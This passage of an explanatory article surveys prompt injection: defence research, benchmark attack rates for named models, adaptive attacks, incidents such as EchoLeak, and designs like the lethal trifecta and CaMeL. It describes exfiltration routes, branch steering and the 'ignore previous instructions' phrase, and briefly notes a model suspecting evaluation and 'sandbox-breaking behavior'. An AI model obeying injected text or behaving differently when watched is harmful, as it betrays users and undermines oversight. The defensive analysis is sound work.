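*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) reports the most impressive results. Its models label every token with one of four sources and apply a large penalty to attention from the model's own tokens or the user's to untrusted text. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, attacks succeeded at most 0.03% of the time on test sets unlike the training data. Without the penalty, success rose to between 12% and 98%, so the low rates depended on it.

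But the penalty applies to all text labeled untrusted, whether or not it contains an instruction. In the training examples with attacks, Zhang and colleagues labeled only the injected sentence as untrusted and treated the surrounding document as permitted content. In practice, nobody knows which sentence is the injection. If the recruiter's system labels the whole CV as untrusted, the model will barely take it in. The researchers acknowledge that their method suppresses legitimate documents as thoroughly as attacks. They suggest finer labels, but deciding which parts of a stranger's document to trust is much of the original problem.

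Attack success rates don't reflect this drawback. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a benchmark that distinguishes between a model that carries out an injected instruction, one that processes it as data and one that ignores it. For example, a correct translation of a letter containing the sentence "send me the file today" includes that sentence. A model that silently drops it would look as secure in an ordinary test as one that translates it.

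The best attempt so far at letting a model read outside text without obeying it is *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, October 2026). Some attention heads are important for following instructions and others for tasks such as copying, so the paper gives each head its own adjustable gates, which multiply the weight of untrusted text by a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a head gives the recruiter's question and the hidden order a weight of 0.5 each, and its gate for untrusted text is 0.1. The hidden order's weight drops to 0.05, and once the head has rescaled the weights to add up to 1, the question has 91% and the hidden order 9%. Other heads can still read the CV as before. In Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, training adjusted only the 46,080 gate values.

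To test the gates, Shilov and colleagues trained another language model to write injections, rewarding it when one worked. The strongest attacker succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. Its success rate fell to 85% with SecAlign, a leading method that trains a model to prefer the user's instruction over an injected one, and to 10% with the gates. For Llama 3.3, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%. Models with the gates also kept nearly all their ability on standard knowledge tests. ASIDE did badly in this comparison because models with the rotation could hardly use tools. Three of the researchers who developed ASIDE worked on the new paper, so the comparison was not run by rivals.

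The gates also have drawbacks. They reduced the share of tasks that Llama 3.3 completed on one of the agent benchmarks from 34% to 18%. When asked to report suspicious emails in another test, GPT-OSS-20B flagged 3% of the injections with the gates and 11% without them.

An attacker with full access to the model also still got through, although reaching a 50% success rate took about three times as much computation, a modest obstacle for anyone who can pay for it. Because the gates reduce the influence of untrusted text but never block it completely, the inseparability theorem still applies to the model. Shilov and colleagues offer no guarantee, and they note that no finite set of tests could provide one.

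These results still weaken the strictest structural view. If the weakness were a fixed property of language models, 46,080 numbers should not have made this much difference. But the results fall far short of the guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

### When the outside text is a lie

Some attacks would still work on a model that never mistook data for an instruction. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The right action depends on whether that claim is true, even though nothing in the email is disguised as a command from the user. An agent that disregards every claim in incoming mail will refuse genuine refunds. Shilov and colleagues point out that some tasks, such as installing a software package, even require following outside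 instructions.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian support this with a short proof. It considers two payment requests that look identical to the agent, one with a genuine approval and one with an invented approval. Because the agent has the same information about both, it must pay both with the same probability. If that probability is 90%, it pays 90% of the fraudulent requests and blocks 10% of the genuine ones. Lowering the probability would stop more fraud but also block more genuine requests. A more intelligent agent would face the same tradeoff unless it had more information, which it could get by asking the head of department or checking a digital signature. The proof doesn't show that such indistinguishable pairs will always exist, because that depends on which checks are available.

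Experiments with 4,200 pairs of emails suggest that current defences are not aimed at text that falsely claims an agent has authority to act. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, which made such a claim in only one version. Two classifiers built to detect injections could barely tell the versions apart. When the user had asked only for a summary, an ordinary Llama model sent an unauthorised reply to 54% of the emails that claimed authority, while a version trained with SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, did so for 88%.

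Other results in the same paper fit the growing-pains view better. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already handled some legitimate requests from a sender, it carried out requests outside its authority 7% of the time, compared with 30% when it had no such history. In another test, GPT-5.4 sent unapproved messages to outsiders in 34% of cases, but in none once the user had stated that outside messages needed approval. Companies learn to write careful instructions with experience.

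*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), an October 2026 survey of how attackers construct injections, describes the field as broadly agreed that prompt injection is "not solvable, only containable." This is a report of expert opinion, based partly on public statements by OpenAI and the NCSC, and not a new proof. *SoK* does show why testing alone can't settle the matter. An injection of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ forms, far more than anyone could try. Most of these are gibberish, though. The survey collected 444,498 attack instructions from twenty public datasets, and the thousands it classified mostly combined several techniques drawn from only a few basic mechanisms. Defenders therefore have a smaller target than 10²⁵⁰ suggests, although common benchmarks cover only part of it.

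### The comparison with people

An email with an invented approval could also fool a human clerk, and companies employ clerks despite that risk. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) bases its approach on this comparison. According to the post, the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks that fraudsters use on people. A company doesn't expect its customer-service staff to see through every lie about a missing refund, so it gives them rules and uses computer systems to limit how much they can pay out. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a person in the agent's position would have, and building those.

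The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected to an earlier version of the comparison between prompt injection and fraud. It argued that fraud exploits human inattention and misplaced trust, which training can reduce, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that only the developer can fix. It also argued that the comparison suggests it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do. The complaint about responsibility is fair, but it doesn't answer OpenAI's practical point, because a limit on refunds works whatever caused the mistake.

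A better objection is that people are much harder to fool. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Barath Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. Hardly any worker would do it. People have instincts about risk, experience of whom to trust and workplace procedures, and they tend to stop when something feels wrong. These defences can also fail, as when a caller pretending to be a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. Still, Schneier and Raghavan judge current models far more gullible than people.

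No one knows how much of that gullibility will last. The essay attributes models' overconfidence and eagerness to please to training choices, which developers could change, but says that resistance to prompt injection needs fundamental advances in AI science. The experiments by Ye and colleagues point to a difference between models and people that better judgement may not remove. A clerk can believe a dishonest letter without mistaking it for her own thoughts, but the models they tested treated outside text in the right style as their own reasoning and acted on it even when the argument was absurd. The comparison with people therefore holds up well for lies about the world, but not for confusion about who is speaking. To guard against that confusion, a company has to rely on limits that stay in force even when the model's judgement has failed completely.

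## How well defences hold when attackers adapt

A company needs to know roughly how often a model's judgement fails before it decides how much to spend on such limits. If failures are becoming rare quickly enough, the growing-pains view could prove right in practice, even though nobody can offer a guarantee. Some AI developers now publish attack success rates for their models, and most of those rates have fallen. How reassuring this is depends on how hard the testers tried to make the attacks succeed.

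### Ranking, marking and detecting

Developers train a model to rank the user's request above outside text by collecting many documents containing injections and teaching the model to respond as if the injections were not there. At Google, an automated attacker writes the injections. Google DeepMind (2025) calls this process "model hardening" and reports that it lowered the attack success rate against Gemini, Google's family of models, without much effect on performance on ordinary tasks.

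Marking outside text as data is easier because it needs no retraining. In Microsoft's version, called spotlighting, the application tells the model not to obey anything between the markers. Marking alone achieved little in the tests in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026). It lowered the attack success rate against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 11.1% to 8.1%. Against the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the rate was 17.4% without marking and 17.5% with it.

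Detection adds a second program, usually a classifier, that reads incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an injection. Some detectors instead test how a model responds to the text. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspicious text. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text.

Developers usually combine these defences. Google runs classifiers alongside its trained model, removes suspicious links and has users confirm some actions. It argues that this forces attackers to use methods that need more resources or are easier to spot.

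### A test of twelve defences

In October 2025, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tried to break twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). They argue that those rates were low because the original tests were weak, using either fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attack programs that weren't adapted to the defence being tested.

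The team's own attacks all worked as a loop. The attacker tried a batch of injections, then wrote the next batch from those that came closest to working. In one version, a language model wrote the injections and was trained on their scores by reinforcement learning. Another bred new injections from the best old ones, and a third used the target model's internal calculations. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the team chose the method it thought most likely to succeed.

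Spotlighting and a similar defence, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but over 95% of the adaptive ones. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, an open model trained with a version of the SecAlign method, rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time, and past the best, PIGuard, 71% of the time. MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its actions, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95% against one who knew how it worked.

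People did even better than programs. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together broke every scenario. Most of their individual attempts may still have failed, since Damianakis and Psounis found that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two other injection contests achieved their goal. A group can therefore break a defence that stops nearly all of its members' attempts.

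Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much that would take. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many criminals would make the effort. Two of the twelve defences were also aimed mainly at jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user, who tries to make a model break its developer's rules. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

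They also mention an exception that matters for the growing-pains view. In earlier research on image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks failed, but training against an attacker that kept improving produced real resistance, at least to that type of attack. AI developers can do the same with language models, and they have far more computing power than the academics who proposed most of the twelve defences.

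### How the scores changed in 2026

The longest public series of results covers Anthropic's models. It comes from benchmarks by Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions to attack AI agents and turns the best entries into tests. Each benchmark estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | Version of the test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
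|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | New benchmark | 0.5% | – | 5.5% | – |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | New benchmark | 0.2% | – | 2.0% | – |
| Opus 5, tested again | Enlarged benchmark | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – |
| Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Enlarged benchmark | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. They can't be compared directly with the later ones, because Anthropic then switched to a new benchmark. The switch is itself a sign of progress. According to TechFeed, Anthropic made it because hardly any of the old benchmark's attacks still worked against recent Claude models.

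The two rows for Opus 5 show how much the choice of test matters. The model's attack success rate within fifteen attempts more than doubled between July and September, from 2.0% to 4.8%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the document that reports the model's safety tests, explains that the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The testers had also switched on a filter that passes some requests to an older model. On the enlarged benchmark, the rate fell by almost four fifths from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, from 4.8% to 1.0%. The published headline figures, 2.0% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1, would suggest that it had only halved.

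Claude's resistance to attacks has improved most where it was weakest, which was in operating a computer through the screen. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 had resisted every attack in a coding test. When it operated a computer, however, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. In Anthropic's equivalent test of Fable 5.1 in September, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, in two of 14 scenarios.

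OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, the company's own attacking model, succeeded against the Sol version of GPT-5.6 in August 2026. Indirect attacks, the kind that threatens agents, succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time, depending on the version. Schneier reports that on Gray Swan's new benchmark, attackers succeeded against Sol within fifteen attempts 20.0% of the time, hardly less than the 20.8% for its predecessor. A developer's own attacking model is a poor test if the developer has also trained the defending model against it, which is why Nasr and colleagues warn against making resistance to any automated attack the goal of a defence.

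Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models, according to a mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat, so figures for them come from other organisations. Gray Swan ran one such test, but Anthropic chose to publish it in its September comparison. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest rival to Claude, with attacks succeeding within fifteen attempts 9.2% of the time. For most of the other rivals, the rate was between 24% and 53%.

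Independent researchers have found a similar but less regular trend. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), attacks through email succeeded 70.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 66.7% against GPT-5.1 and 37.0% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Attacks through the messaging service Slack succeeded 88.9%, 37.0% and 0% of the time against the same models. The percentages move in large steps, which suggests that each is based on few cases. *INFUSE* (2026) found an average success rate of 19.6% across many models, and newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, compared with 8.4% against GPT-5-Nano, a much smaller model.

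### The same models against a stronger attacker

Gray Swan's benchmarks replay existing attacks written by people. Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues on the danger of relying on such tests, and it also uses Shade, an attacking program from Gray Swan that improves through training. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. It succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks, and that version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model in the same scenarios.

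An attack success rate depends on both the model and the attacker, so a low rate may only mean that the attacker was weak. Anthropic calls the stronger test "highly permissive", since a real attacker can't rehearse on the exact task the victim will set. It still plans to use this new version as its main coding test.

Anthropic's detection probes, which inspect what an agent has read before the agent acts on it, cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%. But with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

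For Fable 5.1, the stronger attacker's success rate was 56.87% without probes and 12.80% with them. Every successful attack involved a request that the filter mentioned above had flagged as hacking-related and handed to the older Opus 4.8. None of the attacks worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The new model may be very resistant to these attacks, but the filter may also have already removed the most dangerous requests, because an attack on a coding agent often looks like hacking. Either way, a safeguard against one kind of misuse was sending requests to a model that was easier to attack. Anthropic says it is working on the problem, which is the kind a maturing industry can be expected to fix.

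*BrowseSafe++* (2026), an independent test of seven AI models as browser agents on 1,024 tasks, found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When the attacker could revise each injection up to 64 times, the rate rose to 30.66% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and 92.87% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 had looked like the safest of the seven under fixed attacks, so a buyer who relied on that test would have chosen it over Sonnet 5, which resisted adaptive attacks better.

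Progress in AI also helps attackers. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes how coding assistants such as Claude Code can read a defence's code, work out its assumptions and write injections tailored to them, which raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) had groups of AI agents develop injections together. The most capable models were the best at this, and the injections still worked on current models. If attackers improve as fast as the models they attack, the success rates of fixed attacks could keep falling while the real danger stays about the same.

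According to the same paper, nobody can say whether that is happening, partly because most researchers keep their attacking programs private for fear of misuse. Others therefore can't run last year's attacker against this year's model. The one open program the paper names, Siren, had little success even against the previous generation of models.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the new model said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

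### Why 1% can be too much

In late 2025 Anthropic tested new safeguards for its browser agent. Its own adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 8.0% of the time with no safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

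1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about one in 10,000.

A low attack success rate can also be too high because so many people use agents. If agents around the world encounter 10 million injections a day and one in 100,000 succeeds, there are 100 successful attacks every day.

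Both sums simplify a great deal. The first assumes attempts are independent, and the results for Opus 4.5 show they aren't. With a success rate of 4.7% per attempt, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts, close to the measured 33.6%. After 100 attempts it predicts 99%, but the measured figure was 63%. Attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios and succeed easily in others. In an extreme case, one company in ten might be open to 10% of attempts and the rest to none. The average success rate per attempt would still be 1%, but 100 attempts on a company chosen at random would succeed about 10% of the time, rather than the 63% the formula predicts.

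Defenders can also notice failed attempts. Suppose an attacker succeeds 1% of the time, and each failure has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then shuts the attacker out. The attacker's chance of ever getting in is then about 17%, even with unlimited attempts. Anthropic gives the risk of detection as one reason attacks are harder in practice than in its tests. This protection disappears if the attacker practises on a private copy of the system first.

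The average of 100 successes a day holds whether or not the attempts are independent, but it does depend on the figure of 10 million injections a day. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000. At that density, agents picking pages at random would have to read about a trillion a day to encounter 10 million injections. But attackers can also send injections directly by email. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes, so many days could pass with few successes before one with far more than 100.

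Most successes would do little harm. In *BrowseSafe++*, adapted attacks that only tried to distort Sonnet 5's answer succeeded 40.57% of the time. Those that tried to change something in an application, which is usually worse, succeeded 7.90% of the time. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.43% and 28.52%. The success rate for the few actions a company could not undo therefore matters more than the overall rate.

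### How far better models can go

Some test results support the optimistic view. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In Anthropic's September test, which used a different set of 110 scenarios, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with all safeguards on this time either, but attacks succeeded in seven scenarios without them. Those attacks had been developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test measured how well old attacks work on a newer model, which is what many low-effort attackers will try. AI companies are more cautious about prompt injection. OpenAI still doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it, and Google claims only to have made attacks harder.

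The trend also supports the prediction that better models will make many AI security products unnecessary. A few developers supply most of the models that companies use, so an improvement by one of them reaches a large share of customers at once. New models appear every six to twelve months, and each may make a class of attacks obsolete. A start-up's filter for those attacks would then catch fewer and fewer of them while still raising false alarms.

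Anthropic's results support only part of this prediction. Its probes still stopped most of the attacks that would have succeeded against the model alone, so filters are not yet redundant. But Anthropic built those probes itself, which suggests that model developers may take over the market for filters even if filters remain necessary. The prediction also covers only text that the agent knows is untrusted, such as a public web page, and not lies from an apparently trustworthy source, such as the invented approval for a travel refund.

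AI agents can fail even when their models are good at spotting injections. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, recounts how four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July 2026. One team, from the firm Manifold Security, found that another extension in the user's browser could trigger built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and make it read the user's email and documents. Constantin sees the same flaw behind all four attacks, but this one had little to do with the model's judgement. Even a model that resisted every injection would have carried out the task, because the request arrived through a trusted channel and the assistant didn't check who had sent it. An ordinary software check that the request came from the user would fix this.

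The other finding, from October, concerns Manus, an agent that can read its user's email. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the security firm Salt Labs first sent it an email with a hidden instruction, which Manus recognised and reported to the user. The researchers then disguised an instruction so that the safeguard did not recognise it in time. Manus ran their harmless test code on its server and warned the user only afterwards, so counting warnings alone would have recorded both attacks as caught. The flaw has since been fixed. Salt Labs concluded that inspecting what an agent reads is not enough and that companies also need to control what it does.

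## Designing agents so that a deceived model can do little harm

Some people take a position between the two sides that centers on limiting what an agent can do. They accept the structural view that attackers will sometimes deceive the model, but they think engineers can build systems that tolerate this. Ordinary software enforces the limits with fixed rules, whatever the model has read, so they don't depend on the model resisting every attack.

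David C suggests working out which limits a system needs by assuming that anyone who can put text in front of the model can use its tools directly. For an assistant that reads its user's mail and can send replies, this would mean that any stranger who knows the user's address can search the inbox and send mail in the user's name.

### Three rules for a mail assistant

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) imagines an email that tells his assistant to forward his password-reset messages to a stranger and then delete them. The theft works because the assistant has all three parts of the trifecta: it reads untrusted text, can see private mail and can send information out. Removing any one of the three would prevent the theft.

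The trifecta is a rule about theft. It doesn't cover the deletion in Willison's example, which needs no way of sending anything out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to such damage. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a single session:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
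- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta gives the example of a mail assistant, which a designer can make safer in three ways.

| What the designer removes | How the assistant then works | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from approved senders | Help with enquiries from new customers and other strangers |
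| Private data | It has no access to the real inbox | Answers that draw on earlier correspondence |
| Free communication | It writes only to approved recipients, or the user checks each draft | Replies to strangers while the user is busy |

An assistant without access to the inbox can do little of a mail assistant's job, and Meta mentions this version mainly for testing. Limiting the assistant to mail from approved senders is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because one of them may forward a stranger's message. Most users would probably give up the assistant's ability to send messages freely, since it could still read and summarise everything.

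Software can reduce the loss by changing the limits partway through a task. Meta describes an agent that first does research on the internet and gets access to internal systems only after the software has cut off its outside communication. But the rule doesn't prevent every harm, and Meta lists spam and false answers among the problems that remain. An assistant that reads strangers' mail and can write to anyone could still send spam, even without access to private data.

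Another rule is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. David C credits this rule to an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger isn't allowed to search the user's inbox or write in the user's name, so the assistant can't do either while handling a stranger's email. If a colleague who can see the user's calendar writes to ask for a meeting, the assistant may look for a free hour.

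This rule is easy to understand, but it forbids one of a mail assistant's most useful tasks, answering a customer's question from the user's earlier emails. For that task, the assistant needs the customer's text and the user's permissions at the same time. Enforcing the rule also requires the software to identify who wrote each passage, which is difficult when a colleague's email quotes an outsider.

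### EchoLeak

In 2025 researchers at the security firm Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers office workers' questions using their organisation's mail and documents. The flaw, which they called EchoLeak, involved all three parts of the trifecta. An attacker could have stolen sensitive data just by sending an email, without the recipient doing anything, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The email was the untrusted content, and Copilot already had access to the private data. Copilot could send the data out by putting it in a web address that led to the attacker's server, as Willison (2025) explains.

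The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but there was no evidence that criminals had used it, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. Microsoft said that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, Windows Central reported. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to Information Security Buzz. Customers didn't have to install anything, an advantage over the software of the 1990s.

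Companies usually fix such leaks by closing the particular route the data took, and attackers then look for another. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a leak from a different Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork, in May 2026. Its agents could send mail to the user's own inbox without approval. Those messages could include images from outside servers, and the request for an image could carry data to the attacker.

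Anthropic had a better rule for its Claude assistant, which could open only web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. An exception let Claude also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Ayush Paul published an attack using a website with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. The site could get Claude to reveal the user's name, home city and employer by following the links that spelled them out. Anthropic removed the exception.

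These were mistakes in ordinary software, and each had an ordinary fix, which gives the growing-pains view some support. But the designer has to find every way out of the system, including any that a new tool creates.

### Letting the assistant read without letting strangers decide

Blocking every channel through which an assistant could send data out would also stop it from answering mail. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) therefore propose six designs meant to let an agent read untrusted text and still act, without the text being able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable security guarantees, so each design gives up some generality.

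The strictest design lets the model choose from a fixed menu of actions and never shows it the results. Emails can't influence an assistant built this way, but the assistant can't summarise them either. Another design suits a request to collect this month's invoices. A separate model reads each email and may answer only yes or no when asked whether it contains an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious email misclassified as an invoice, but that email can't affect how the assistant treats the others.

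For more varied tasks, Willison proposed in 2023 that developers divide the work between two models. The privileged model plans the task and uses the tools but never sees outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built on this idea in CaMeL, published in 2025.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to find the accountant's address in the latest email and send her the March invoice. The privileged model sees only this request and turns it into a short program, written in a restricted version of Python:

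```python
mail = get_latest_email()
address = quarantined_model("Find the accountant's address", mail)
invoice = find_file("March invoice")
send_email(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

The plan is complete before any model reads the email. An instruction in the email to forward password-reset messages has no effect, because the program has no line that looks for such messages and the quarantined model has no tools.

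The attacker can still influence the value of `address`. Hidden text in the email may cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, and the last line would then send the invoice there. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledges that his own proposal had this flaw.

CaMeL deals with this in the interpreter, the software that runs the program line by line. The interpreter labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. It labels `mail` as coming from outside and gives `address` the same label because `address` was worked out from `mail`. The label depends only on where the value came from, so a convincing address is treated the same as a suspicious one.

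The interpreter enforces the policy just before each tool runs. A policy for `send_email` might require the recipient to be someone the user trusts. If the accountant is on the user's list of contacts, the invoice goes out. If the address is unknown, the interpreter stops and asks the user. This check doesn't use a language model, so deceiving one doesn't help the attacker.

A fixed plan without labels would protect the user much less. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a stranger's email could still influence the text of a reply and get the assistant to hide private information there in invisible characters. Even with labels, the quarantined model can return a false summary.

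### What the protection costs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected a mail assistant to lose little usefulness by following a fixed plan, because the order of its actions rarely depends on what an email says. Tests of CaMeL on wider sets of tasks have found larger losses. Many of these tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted prompt injections.

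Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as with the policies off. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the paper's own system, completed 59 and let a few attacks through. Both papers promote alternatives to CaMeL, and its code had to be adapted for the *SecureClaw* test, so the exact figures deserve some caution. CaMeL is also much slower than simple filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

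One reason for the lost tasks is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing what its tools will return. If the user says "send this person whatever she's asking for", the model has to write a program before it knows what she wants. Stronger models do this better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on professional tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. That supports the growing-pains view, since the loss may keep shrinking as models improve, even if the design stays the same.

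But Peters-Gill and colleagues had switched the policies off. The 13.4-point loss they measured therefore comes from a fixed plan alone, without the check that stops the invoice from going to the attacker. How much protection a fixed plan gives depends on the task. Garby and colleagues divided the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking test into two groups. In 97 of them, a fixed plan was generally enough, because it contained no step that the attacker could use. A plan for summarising recent payments, for example, has no step that sends money. In the other 47, the plan contained a step that the attacker could use, and security depended on controlling the data.

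Performance losses are larger when an agent operates a computer through the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan for everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo. With the strongest models, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of unprotected ones.

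They were also open to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, a plan may have the agent close a cookie notice if one appears. An attacker can make an advertisement look like a cookie notice, so that the agent follows its plan exactly but clicks on the advertisement and lands on a malicious site. A policy is little help here, because "click at this point on the screen" has no clear meaning, unlike "send an email to this address".

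Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labels. If a program emails an outsider only when the user's bank balance is high, the email reveals something about the balance even without mentioning it, so CaMeL blocks it. But CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it. A program can be written so that a high balance makes it skip the line that would change a variable. The variable then still counts as public, and a later line can use it to decide whether to send the email. The gap is hard to exploit because outsiders can't normally write the program, but CaMeL came with no proof ruling out such gaps.

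Their alternative has a computer-checked proof, and its protection is always on. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. It does this with a command called "endorse", which a plan can use to mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the command, this attack failed, but so did honest requests of the same kind. The travel refund with an invented approval poses the same problem, and tracking where data comes from can't solve it when the user has asked the agent to trust the source.

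### Users who approve everything

When a rule would block something useful, most of these designs leave the decision to the user. Meta's rule lets an agent have all three properties if a person approves its actions, and CaMeL requires the user's approval before it writes to an unknown address. The protection then depends on how carefully people read the approval requests.

Developers seem to read permission requests carelessly. In a study of 1,053 paid developers that Anthropic published in August 2026, testers replaced one request partway through a coding session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Willison, who reports the result, had long warned that people who have to click "OK" every few steps stop paying attention. Paid participants may have been less careful than they would be on their own computers, but a safeguard that fails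 more than four times in five would need to become much better to be worth relying on.

Anthropic ran the study to support Claude Code's "auto mode", in which an automatic check replaces most of the questions. The check would have blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the developers did, and Anthropic made auto mode the default in most plans that month. However, the check is itself an AI system, so it can make the kind of mistakes that CaMeL's interpreter was meant to exclude. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant questions, but would still rather run agents without access to anything that could cause serious harm.

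Approval could work better if the assistant asked less often and about things the user understands. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that checking a draft email is only a small burden on a computer, though harder through a voice assistant. Good policies reduce the number of questions, but someone has to write them and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's cloud permission system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that approvals that users passively click through may create only an "illusion of oversight".

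### Permissions passed between agents

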